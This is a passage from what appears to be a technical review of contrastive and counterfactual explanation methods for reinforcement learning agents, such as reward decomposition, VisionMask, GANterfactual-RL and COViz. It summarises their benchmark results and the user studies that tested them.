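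The network makes N + 1 reward predictions for each action, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything later. Training moves each prediction towards the next state's prediction for one step sooner, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next step. If N would be very large, each prediction can cover a group of steps instead of one.

Towers and colleagues retrained DQN agents on three Atari games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Each new agent learned first from the old one's recorded play and then from 4 million steps of its own, about 8% of the 50 million in a typical Atari training run. One retraining run took around seven hours on a V100 graphics card. The modified training ran at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for ordinary DQN, partly because it also had to run the old agent's network.

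| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores are from one training run per game with N = 25. The researchers also varied N and the group size, with three runs for each setting, and found no significant loss of performance. The retrained agent's action values came close to the original's, but it is still a different agent, so an explanation of its choices may not always apply to the original.

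With N = 40, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. Training counts each reward in these games as one point, so the expected reward at a step is also the agent's estimated probability of scoring at that step. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps.

The researchers produced a contrastive explanation by comparing firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine. The predicted reward came slightly earlier with firing, after which the two sets of predictions converged. An agent that did nothing would probably fire a moment later. As in COViz, a single different action made little lasting difference, but here the developer could see that without running the game.

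*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines both kinds of split, so an agent can predict each type of reward at each future step. The agent can also predict events, whether or not they carry a reward. A prediction such as the chance of being next to a trap four steps from now is close to what the 2018 method gets from its simulations. Other researchers have split action values by future state or by state transition, but Towers and colleagues note that neither approach has been shown to work in complex environments.

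### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra models beside the agent and leave the agent itself alone. This is a later version of the Alabdulkarim and Riedl method that compares the agent's run with the user's alternative. Each source of reward has its own model, called an influence predictor, which learns from the agent's experience:

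U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Because of the absolute value, a predictor for stairs gives high values near stairs even though falling down them is bad. The maximum makes the predictor estimate how soon an agent could fall down the stairs if falling were its goal. The predictor therefore measures how close the danger is, not how likely the actual agent is to fall.

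This method needs a simulator or a learned model, because it compares the predictors' values along the agent's run and the user's alternative, but it doesn't need a trained foil policy. It handles longer alternatives than ESP does, as long as the user can give them as a fixed list of actions.

The researchers tested two predictors in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and 15 in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In MiniGrid, the predictors' combined values favoured the agent's chosen action in 72% of cases overall, and in 83% of cases where at least one influence was above 0.1. According to the 2022 preprint by Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, the predictors' discount factor was 0.5, so a reward of 1 has an influence below 0.1 when it is more than four moves away. The predictors were therefore most faithful very close to a goal or a hazard.

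In Crafter, the predictors' total differed from the agent's own value by an average of 3.1% over nine runs. The researchers trained the Crafter predictors with an algorithm that estimates values under the current policy, which may explain the close match. But the action with the highest combined influence matched the agent's choice only 73% of the time. Two actions can have nearly the same value, so even a small error can change which one appears best.

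The Crafter training lasted about 9 million steps on a single A40 graphics card, but the preprint doesn't report how much the 15 predictors slowed it down. The predictors need the agent's training experience, so to explain a finished agent, a developer must have saved that experience or must train the agent again.

In a MiniGrid study with 81 people, 86% of those who saw these explanations predicted both of the agent's later choices correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw none. Among people who saw the agent's action values instead, 67% got both right, which wasn't significantly different statistically from the result with explanations. The Crafter study had 96 participants and replaced the game's familiar objects with unrelated pictures, so people couldn't rely on their knowledge of Minecraft. The share of correct predictions rose from 41% to 72% after the explanation, while it stayed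 at 28% for people who saw the agent's values.

### Explaining choices from pixels

The methods so far describe rewards or features that a designer has named. Two others work directly with images and do not change the agent, so they are easier to add to an existing Atari agent.

#### VisionMask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present VisionMask, a network that produces one saliency map for every action the agent could take. The map for "left" should highlight the parts of the screen that would lead the agent to go left. To train it, the program covers everything outside a map with background and shows the result to the agent, whose own network stays frozen. The training has three aims:

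- The map for the agent's chosen action should lead it to that action, and the maps for other actions shouldn't.
- The parts of the screen outside a map should give the agent no reason to prefer any action.
- The maps should be small, since a map of the whole screen would achieve the first aim without explaining anything.

The researchers tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a highway simulator, and compared it with five other ways of making saliency maps. In the table below, accuracy is the share of covered images for which the agent still chose its original action. The insertion score measures how quickly the probability of that action rises as the program reveals pixels, starting with the most important. Higher is better for both.

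| Environment | Accuracy, VisionMask | Accuracy, best alternative | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9% | 92.2% | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.3% | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 84.2% | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Highway driving | 98.1% | 97.6% | 25.8 | 25.6 |

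VisionMask scores highest throughout, although its lead is small in half of the environments. The accuracy comparison favours it somewhat, because it is trained directly to produce maps that preserve the agent's choice. The scores also depend on what fills the covered areas. On Super Mario Bros, filling them with black instead of the game's background lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7. An agent may react oddly to a screen that never occurs in the game, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent uses the highlighted pixels in the same way during normal play.

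Editing the image gives a more direct test. In one scene, Mario moved left and the map highlighted a Piranha Plant. When the researchers removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead. In Seaquest, removing a highlighted shark made the agent stop firing.

Training takes modest computation, but every agent needs its own VisionMask model. Ten passes through the Super Mario Bros data took 0.68 hours. In a study with 63 people, participants said in over 89% of responses that the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether participants actually understood the decisions better.

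A saliency map can show that the plant matters, but not what would happen if Mario went right. The user has to infer that the plant would bite him, which is the kind of consequence van der Waa and colleagues wanted to explain.

#### GANterfactual-RL

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates a new screen instead of highlighting parts of the existing one. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognized the path. If removing the ghost makes the agent take the path, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

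The method collects screens from the agent's play and sorts them by the action the agent chose. It then trains StarGAN, an image-translation network, to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The network learns to make realistic screens and to change them back into the originals, which discourages it from altering irrelevant details. The method also removes duplicate screens and balances the number of examples for each action. For one Pac-Man agent, skipping these two steps reduced the share of successful images from 59% to 45%.

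The tests covered three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and two Space Invaders agents. Between 46% and 70% of the generated screens made the agent choose the intended action, compared with 17% to 28% for the 2019 method for Atari counterfactual states. Generating a screen took about 0.011 seconds. The times reported in the EARL experiments were also very short, but came after hours of preparation.

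In 30% to 54% of these explanations, depending on the agent, the agent therefore wouldn't do what the caption claims. A program could catch these failures by running the agent on each new screen before showing it to the user. This would take one extra decision per screen, but some questions would then have no answer. Another weakness is that the method generates only one frame, while the agents receive four consecutive ones. The test repeats that frame four times, so every object appears to stand still.

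In the user study, people saw five screens from each Pac-Man agent and had to identify the object that mattered most to its decisions. The 23 people who saw the new counterfactuals scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.18 for the 28 people who saw the 2019 version and 0.8 for the 30 people who saw only the original screens. But the first group was no better at choosing which agent should play for them, and no more satisfied with what they saw. Some complained about visual flaws in the images.

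Huber and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies that used similar tasks, in which participants earned 37% of the available points with saliency maps and 60% with reward decomposition. The paper gives 50% for its own counterfactuals, though a score of 1.65 out of three is 55%. Different people took part in each study, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents designed for explanation have an advantage.

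### A difference of probabilities

In BXRL, Rachum and colleagues also use their behaviour measure m(π) to turn the question "why a rather than b?" into a number. For an agent in situation o, it is

m(π) = π(a | o) − π(b | o)

If a driving agent overtakes with probability 0.7 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2, m is 0.5. The program only has to run the agent's network once, without simulating anything. The same form can also compare two situations, for example to show how much more likely the agent is to overtake on a dry road than on a wet one.

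The number m measures the preference but doesn't explain it, so Rachum and colleagues propose feeding it into existing methods, including COUNTERPOL. Another of these methods, data attribution, looks for the training experiences that pushed m up or down. It compares the direction in which each experience changed the network with the direction that would raise m. It covers only a single round of training, so it misses experiences that mattered because they led the agent to better data later.

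Another option is to use *Shapley values*, which divide m fairly among the features the agent observes. An explanation might be that the distance to the next car added 0.23 to m and the relative speed subtracted 0.11. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations.

Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented any of these combinations. They did build HighJax, a fast version of a highway simulator, and used it to measure a behaviour during training. They picked six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a collision, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right. After about 4 million steps, it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. The researchers worked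 out this reason from the rewards, and offer the behaviour as a test case for future explanation methods.

The formula suits agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, so m is always 1 for the question "why this action rather than that one?" A developer could first convert the action values into probabilities, but the result would depend on the conversion.

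Unlike the single-action methods, a behaviour measure can describe a habit such as tailgating, but not the habit's consequences. Two agents with the same tendency to tailgate would get the same score even if only one of them usually braked in time.

### The alternatives each method can explain

| Method | Change to the agent | Simulation for each answer | Alternative it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
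| ESP | Trained with GVFs from the start | None | One action |
| Reward decomposition | Trained on a divided reward | None | One action |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Retrained from an existing agent | None | One action |
| Experiential Explanations | None, but needs its training experience | Two runs | One action or a fixed sequence |
| VisionMask | None | None | One action, through the pixels that favour it |
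| GANterfactual-RL | None | None | Another state |
| BXRL | None | None | Different action probabilities in chosen situations; no explanation method yet |

None of these methods answers the 2018 paper's example question, about going right until the wall and then up, without running anything. A GVF can describe any policy, so a developer could train a second set for the foil and get predictions from any starting state without a rollout. But the developer would first have to define the foil policy and do that extra training. The agent would not use the new predictions to make its decisions, so the comparison would no longer be sound in Lin and colleagues' sense.

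A compromise would be to simulate only the part of the route that the user specified and let the agent's GVFs predict the rest. If the foil lasts m steps, the prediction for a feature f is

f₀ + γf₁ + … + γ^(m−1) f_(m−1) + γ^m Q_f(s_m, a_m)

where s_m is the state in which the agent takes over again and a_m is the action it prefers there. With 738 rollouts, a ten-step foil would take 7,380 simulator steps instead of the 36,900 needed for a horizon of 50. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and it has an obvious weak point. The foil may leave the agent somewhere it rarely went in training, like the cart near the left edge of its track, and the GVFs are least reliable in exactly those states.

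## Whether people can use the contrast

A simulator can run two policies for thousands of steps, but a person still has to read the comparison. The 2018 method shortens the comparison by listing only what happens under one policy and not the other. This can work for a few steps on a grid, but over longer runs the list tends to be either empty or far too long.

### Set differences over long runs

Suppose the agent is next to a trap on 5% of its steps, and the steps are independent. The chance that "next to a trap" appears at least once in a 100-step run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the foil policy has the same rate, both runs almost certainly contain the concept, so the set difference leaves it out.

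That is the right result when the policies don't differ, but the same thing happens when they do. The last column of this table assumes that the foil policy is next to a trap on 15% of steps, three times as often as the agent is.

| Steps in each run | Agent's run contains the concept | Concept appears in the symmetric difference, equal rates | Concept appears in the symmetric difference, foil's rate tripled |
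|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.5% | 38.9% | 55.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

With six steps, the explanation often includes a difference that is due only to chance, though a real difference is more likely to appear. With 100 steps, tripling the exposure to traps makes the concept less likely to appear in the explanation, because the foil's run is even more certain to contain it.

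Real concepts often hold for several steps in a row, as when an agent walks along a wall, so the difference usually empties more slowly than this. Pooling many rollouts empties it faster, so more data removes the remaining differences instead of sharpening the comparison. In 738 runs of 50 steps, even a concept that holds on one step in 10,000 has a 97.5% chance of appearing at least once.

Comparing whole descriptions has the opposite problem. Twenty yes-or-no predicates allow about a million (2²⁰) descriptions. If all were equally likely, two 100-step runs would have only about a 1% chance of sharing a description, and the explanation could contain 200 descriptions of 20 predicates each. Real runs would overlap more because some descriptions are far more common than others. But a single wrong predicate makes a shared description look unique, and if each predicate is correct 98% of the time,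 about a third of the descriptions contain an error.

The 82-person pilot used examples from a small grid, where neither problem was likely to show up.

### What to report instead

The easiest fix is to report counts. "Next to a trap on 15 steps instead of 5" remains informative however long the run is. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) similarly takes an agent's beliefs about which states it will reach after its best action and subtracts the beliefs for its second-best action. Its examples are all small problems, namely blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a taxi. A map of every state in an Atari game would be far too large, so one would have to count concepts instead.

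Counting has its own weakness, because the biggest difference may not matter. Here are some invented averages for two policies in a large grid:

| Concept | Agent, per run | Foil, per run | Difference | Reward each time | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step next to a wall | 40 | 25 | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| Step in the forest | 12 | 4 | +8 | −1 | −8 |
| Fall into a trap | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −100 | +15 |

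Ranking by effect on the reward puts the traps first, and they are the reason the agent's route is better. The walls have no effect on the reward but come first in a ranking by frequency. A set difference over many runs would omit all three. The ranking by effect is easy to calculate when each concept has its own reward. A concept such as "next to a trap" has none, so ranking it requires learned weights like those behind minimal sufficient explanations.

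Neither repair shows a delay, so the explanation also has to give the times. Towers and colleagues do this for expected rewards, and a program could similarly report when each concept first occurs. Random events make these times vary, so "early" or "late" may be more accurate than an exact step.

When whole descriptions differ, a program can search for the shortest condition that separates them instead of listing them all. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) use this approach for teams of agents in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. If a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, the program might answer that task B "may" need to be completed. It uses "may" because the recorded runs don't show whether B has to come before C.

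The new method shortens the answers but doesn't guarantee that people can read them. For questions about when agents perform a task, it produced 11 conditions with nine search-and-rescue robots and seven tasks, while an older approach adapted from Hayes and Shah produced 54. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the new method still produced 153 conditions, all of them uncertain.

A developer can also show only the most informative moments of a run, but the choice of ranking matters. In both LunarLander and Acrobot, *Know your Trajectory* found that some alternatives were better than the path selected by ranking on gaps between action values. The most dramatic moments may also be unusual, so a user who sees only near-crashes could get a misleading idea of how the agent normally drives.

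### Complete and contrastive descriptions of a policy

All these repairs assume that people benefit from seeing only the differences. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested a version of that assumption in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*

Participants first memorized the policy of a player called Alice in a 20 × 20 maze. Alice moves up in the lower half, moves down in the upper half, and stays put if the way is blocked. Participants then saw a decision tree that described another player's policy, and had to predict that player's move from a marked position. The tree was either complete, with an action at the end of every branch, or contrastive, with an action only where the player differed from Alice and the label "same as Alice" elsewhere.

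Small trees had four or five endpoints and large trees had nine or ten. The researchers tested all four size combinations, using policies for which both kinds of tree matched the player's behaviour at least 99% of the time. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each size combination with each kind of tree. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice, which left 51.

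| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Complete felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete was faster and felt easier |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete was faster |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |

Complete trees generally did better when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 answers per cell, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The 8-point lead for small contrastive trees is a difference of four answers.

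Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. Whenever a branch ended in "same as Alice", participants had to work out what Alice would do. Forgetting the policy wasn't the main problem, since 98% of participants passed a memory check halfway through the contrastive questions.

The result doesn't show that people would do badly with explanations of consequences. The trees described a player's actions, not their consequences, and the policies were randomly generated rules with no goal. Someone who asks "why didn't you go right?" also already has the foil in mind, so they don't have to memorize it. The study does count against the idea that leaving out shared information always helps. An explanation that lists only the differences makes the reader supply the rest, so it helps only if it saves enough reading to be worth that effort.

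The saving could be much greater for a realistic policy, whose complete tree might have thousands of endpoints. Narayanan and colleagues expect larger trees to favour the contrastive version, but they tested only trees that fit on a screen.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides some evidence about the length of contrastive explanations. BDI agents choose between hand-written plans according to their beliefs and goals. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons. If the user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, two are enough. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

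This filter removes shared reasons rather than shared events, so a long run doesn't leave it with nothing to remove. The result doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning agents, because they usually have no written plans from which a program could read the reasons.

Winikoff also analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Median trust was 3.5 out of 5 for the robot with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. When people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

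In one scenario where the full explanation did better, the contrastive version explained why the robot hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suspects that participants weren't expecting the robot to throw it. This fits Besch and Gerstenberg's finding that the foil should be something the questioner thinks could have happened. Participants weren't asked to predict anything, so the study can't show whether the additional trust came with better understanding.

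### Two studies of COViz

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could work out which behaviours a driving agent was rewarded for most. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, for example, earned 8 points for keeping right, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants saw four scenarios per agent, then answered questions about which of two behaviours earned it more points.

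In the first study, each person saw one of four types of explanation. The plain summary showed only the agent's driving. COViz added the outcome of the agent's second-best action, and reward decomposition used bars to show how much each type of reward contributed to the agent's choice. The fourth type combined COViz with the bars. In the second study, everyone saw all the types except the plain summary, each with a different agent.

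| Explanation | Study 1: participants | Study 1: correct | Study 2: correct (49 participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 27 | 31% | – |
| COViz | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 27 | 64% | 63% |

Combining the video with the bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. This makes sense because the video shows what the other action leads to, while the bars show which results the agent values. The gain was largest for the agent that preferred the right-hand lane, whose behavior was hard to interpret because it also had to change lanes to get there.

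Some of the gain may have come from showing more reward bars. The bars shown alone appear to have covered only the agent's chosen action, while the combined version had bars for both actions, so participants could compare the rewards directly and might have done better even without the video. A group that saw both sets of bars and no video would separate the two effects. In the second study, practice may also have helped because the combination always came last, but the first study didn't have this problem.

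The evidence for COViz alone is weaker. Its score of 42% is higher than the plain summary's 31%, but the paper reports no significance test of the difference. Amitai and colleagues say the COViz and reward decomposition scores are better than random but do not give the chance level. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, and both scores would be below chance. A third option, such as "equally", would lower chance to about 33%.

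The choice of states also affected the results. In a further experiment, the researchers picked states according to how often the agent encountered them. All three explanations helped about equally when the states were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they weren't.

People judged poorly which explanations helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although they scored far higher with the combination. In the first study, people who saw COViz alone rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 but got most answers wrong.

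COViz changes a single action, so these studies don't test a foil policy. DISAGREEMENTS, an earlier tool by Amitai and Amir (2022), is closer because it compares two complete agents. It finds states where they would act differently and shows both continuations side by side. According to Narayanan and colleagues, people were better at picking the superior agent with this tool than with a separate summary of each. This result is encouraging for the 2018 method, although choosing the better agent is easier than understanding why an agent behaves as it does.

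### Predicting what an agent will do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, not only what they think of it. A common test is to have people predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score but reveals little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. The explanation also must not give away the answer. To test a foil policy fairly, researchers could explain the agent's choice of route in one place and ask people to predict its route somewhere else.

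Alabdulkarim and colleagues did almost exactly this in their MiniGrid study, choosing which object was dangerous only after each participant's first guess, so that everyone started out wrong and had something to learn. Participants who saw contrastive explanations then made significantly more correct predictions than those given no explanation, but not significantly more than those who saw heat maps of the agent's values (86% against 63%). In their written reasons, 71% of those who saw the contrastive explanations relied on the kind of information these contained, compared with 21% for the heat maps.

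That was still a small grid, and participants only had to choose between up and down. Madumal and colleagues also found better predictions in their reduced version of StarCraft II.

Boggess and colleagues tested their "why not" explanations on 21 people. Participants saw a map on which a team of robots had failed to complete a task, read an explanation, and predicted what would happen on another map. They did significantly better with the new explanations than with those adapted from Hayes and Shah. Both versions answered the same "why not" question, so the study doesn't show whether a contrast helps. It also used only four robots and four tasks, a much smaller problem than the warehouse that produced 153 conditions.

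Results were less encouraging in a full Atari game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. For each question, 100 participants saw a screen and an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

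| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

None of these explanations compares the agent's behaviour with a foil, but the results are relevant to designing one that does. The two explanations that showed something about the future did best, which supports explaining consequences. The video did much better than the list of expected rewards, even though the list gives precise timing. People did well with the list mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life (50.5%), probably because that agent's rewards were the only negative ones. Most people may therefore need pictures or named events before they can use information about timing.

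Confidence was misleading here too. People who felt "very confident" after reading a description of the next action answered correctly only 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues note that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

Winikoff describes a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues that compared contrastive explanations with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive ones didn't significantly improve people's understanding of an autonomous vehicle, but they did make people significantly better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That judgment depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which a contrast shows directly.

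*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the 2018 method's use of simulation. In its system, AXIS, a language model queries a driving simulator before writing an explanation. A query can test what would happen if a car changed lanes at a certain moment, or if another car weren't there. The model can run several rounds of queries, then summarize the results in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a set difference.

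The evaluation of AXIS used five language models and ten traffic scenarios with up to five vehicles. For four of the models, the explanations improved predictions of a vehicle's goal by 23% over the baselines. Predictions of its next action improved or stayed about the same. Another language model made these predictions, not people. People can tire or lose track when reading a long list of simulated outcomes, and a language model doesn't, so the scores may overstate how much the explanations would help a person.
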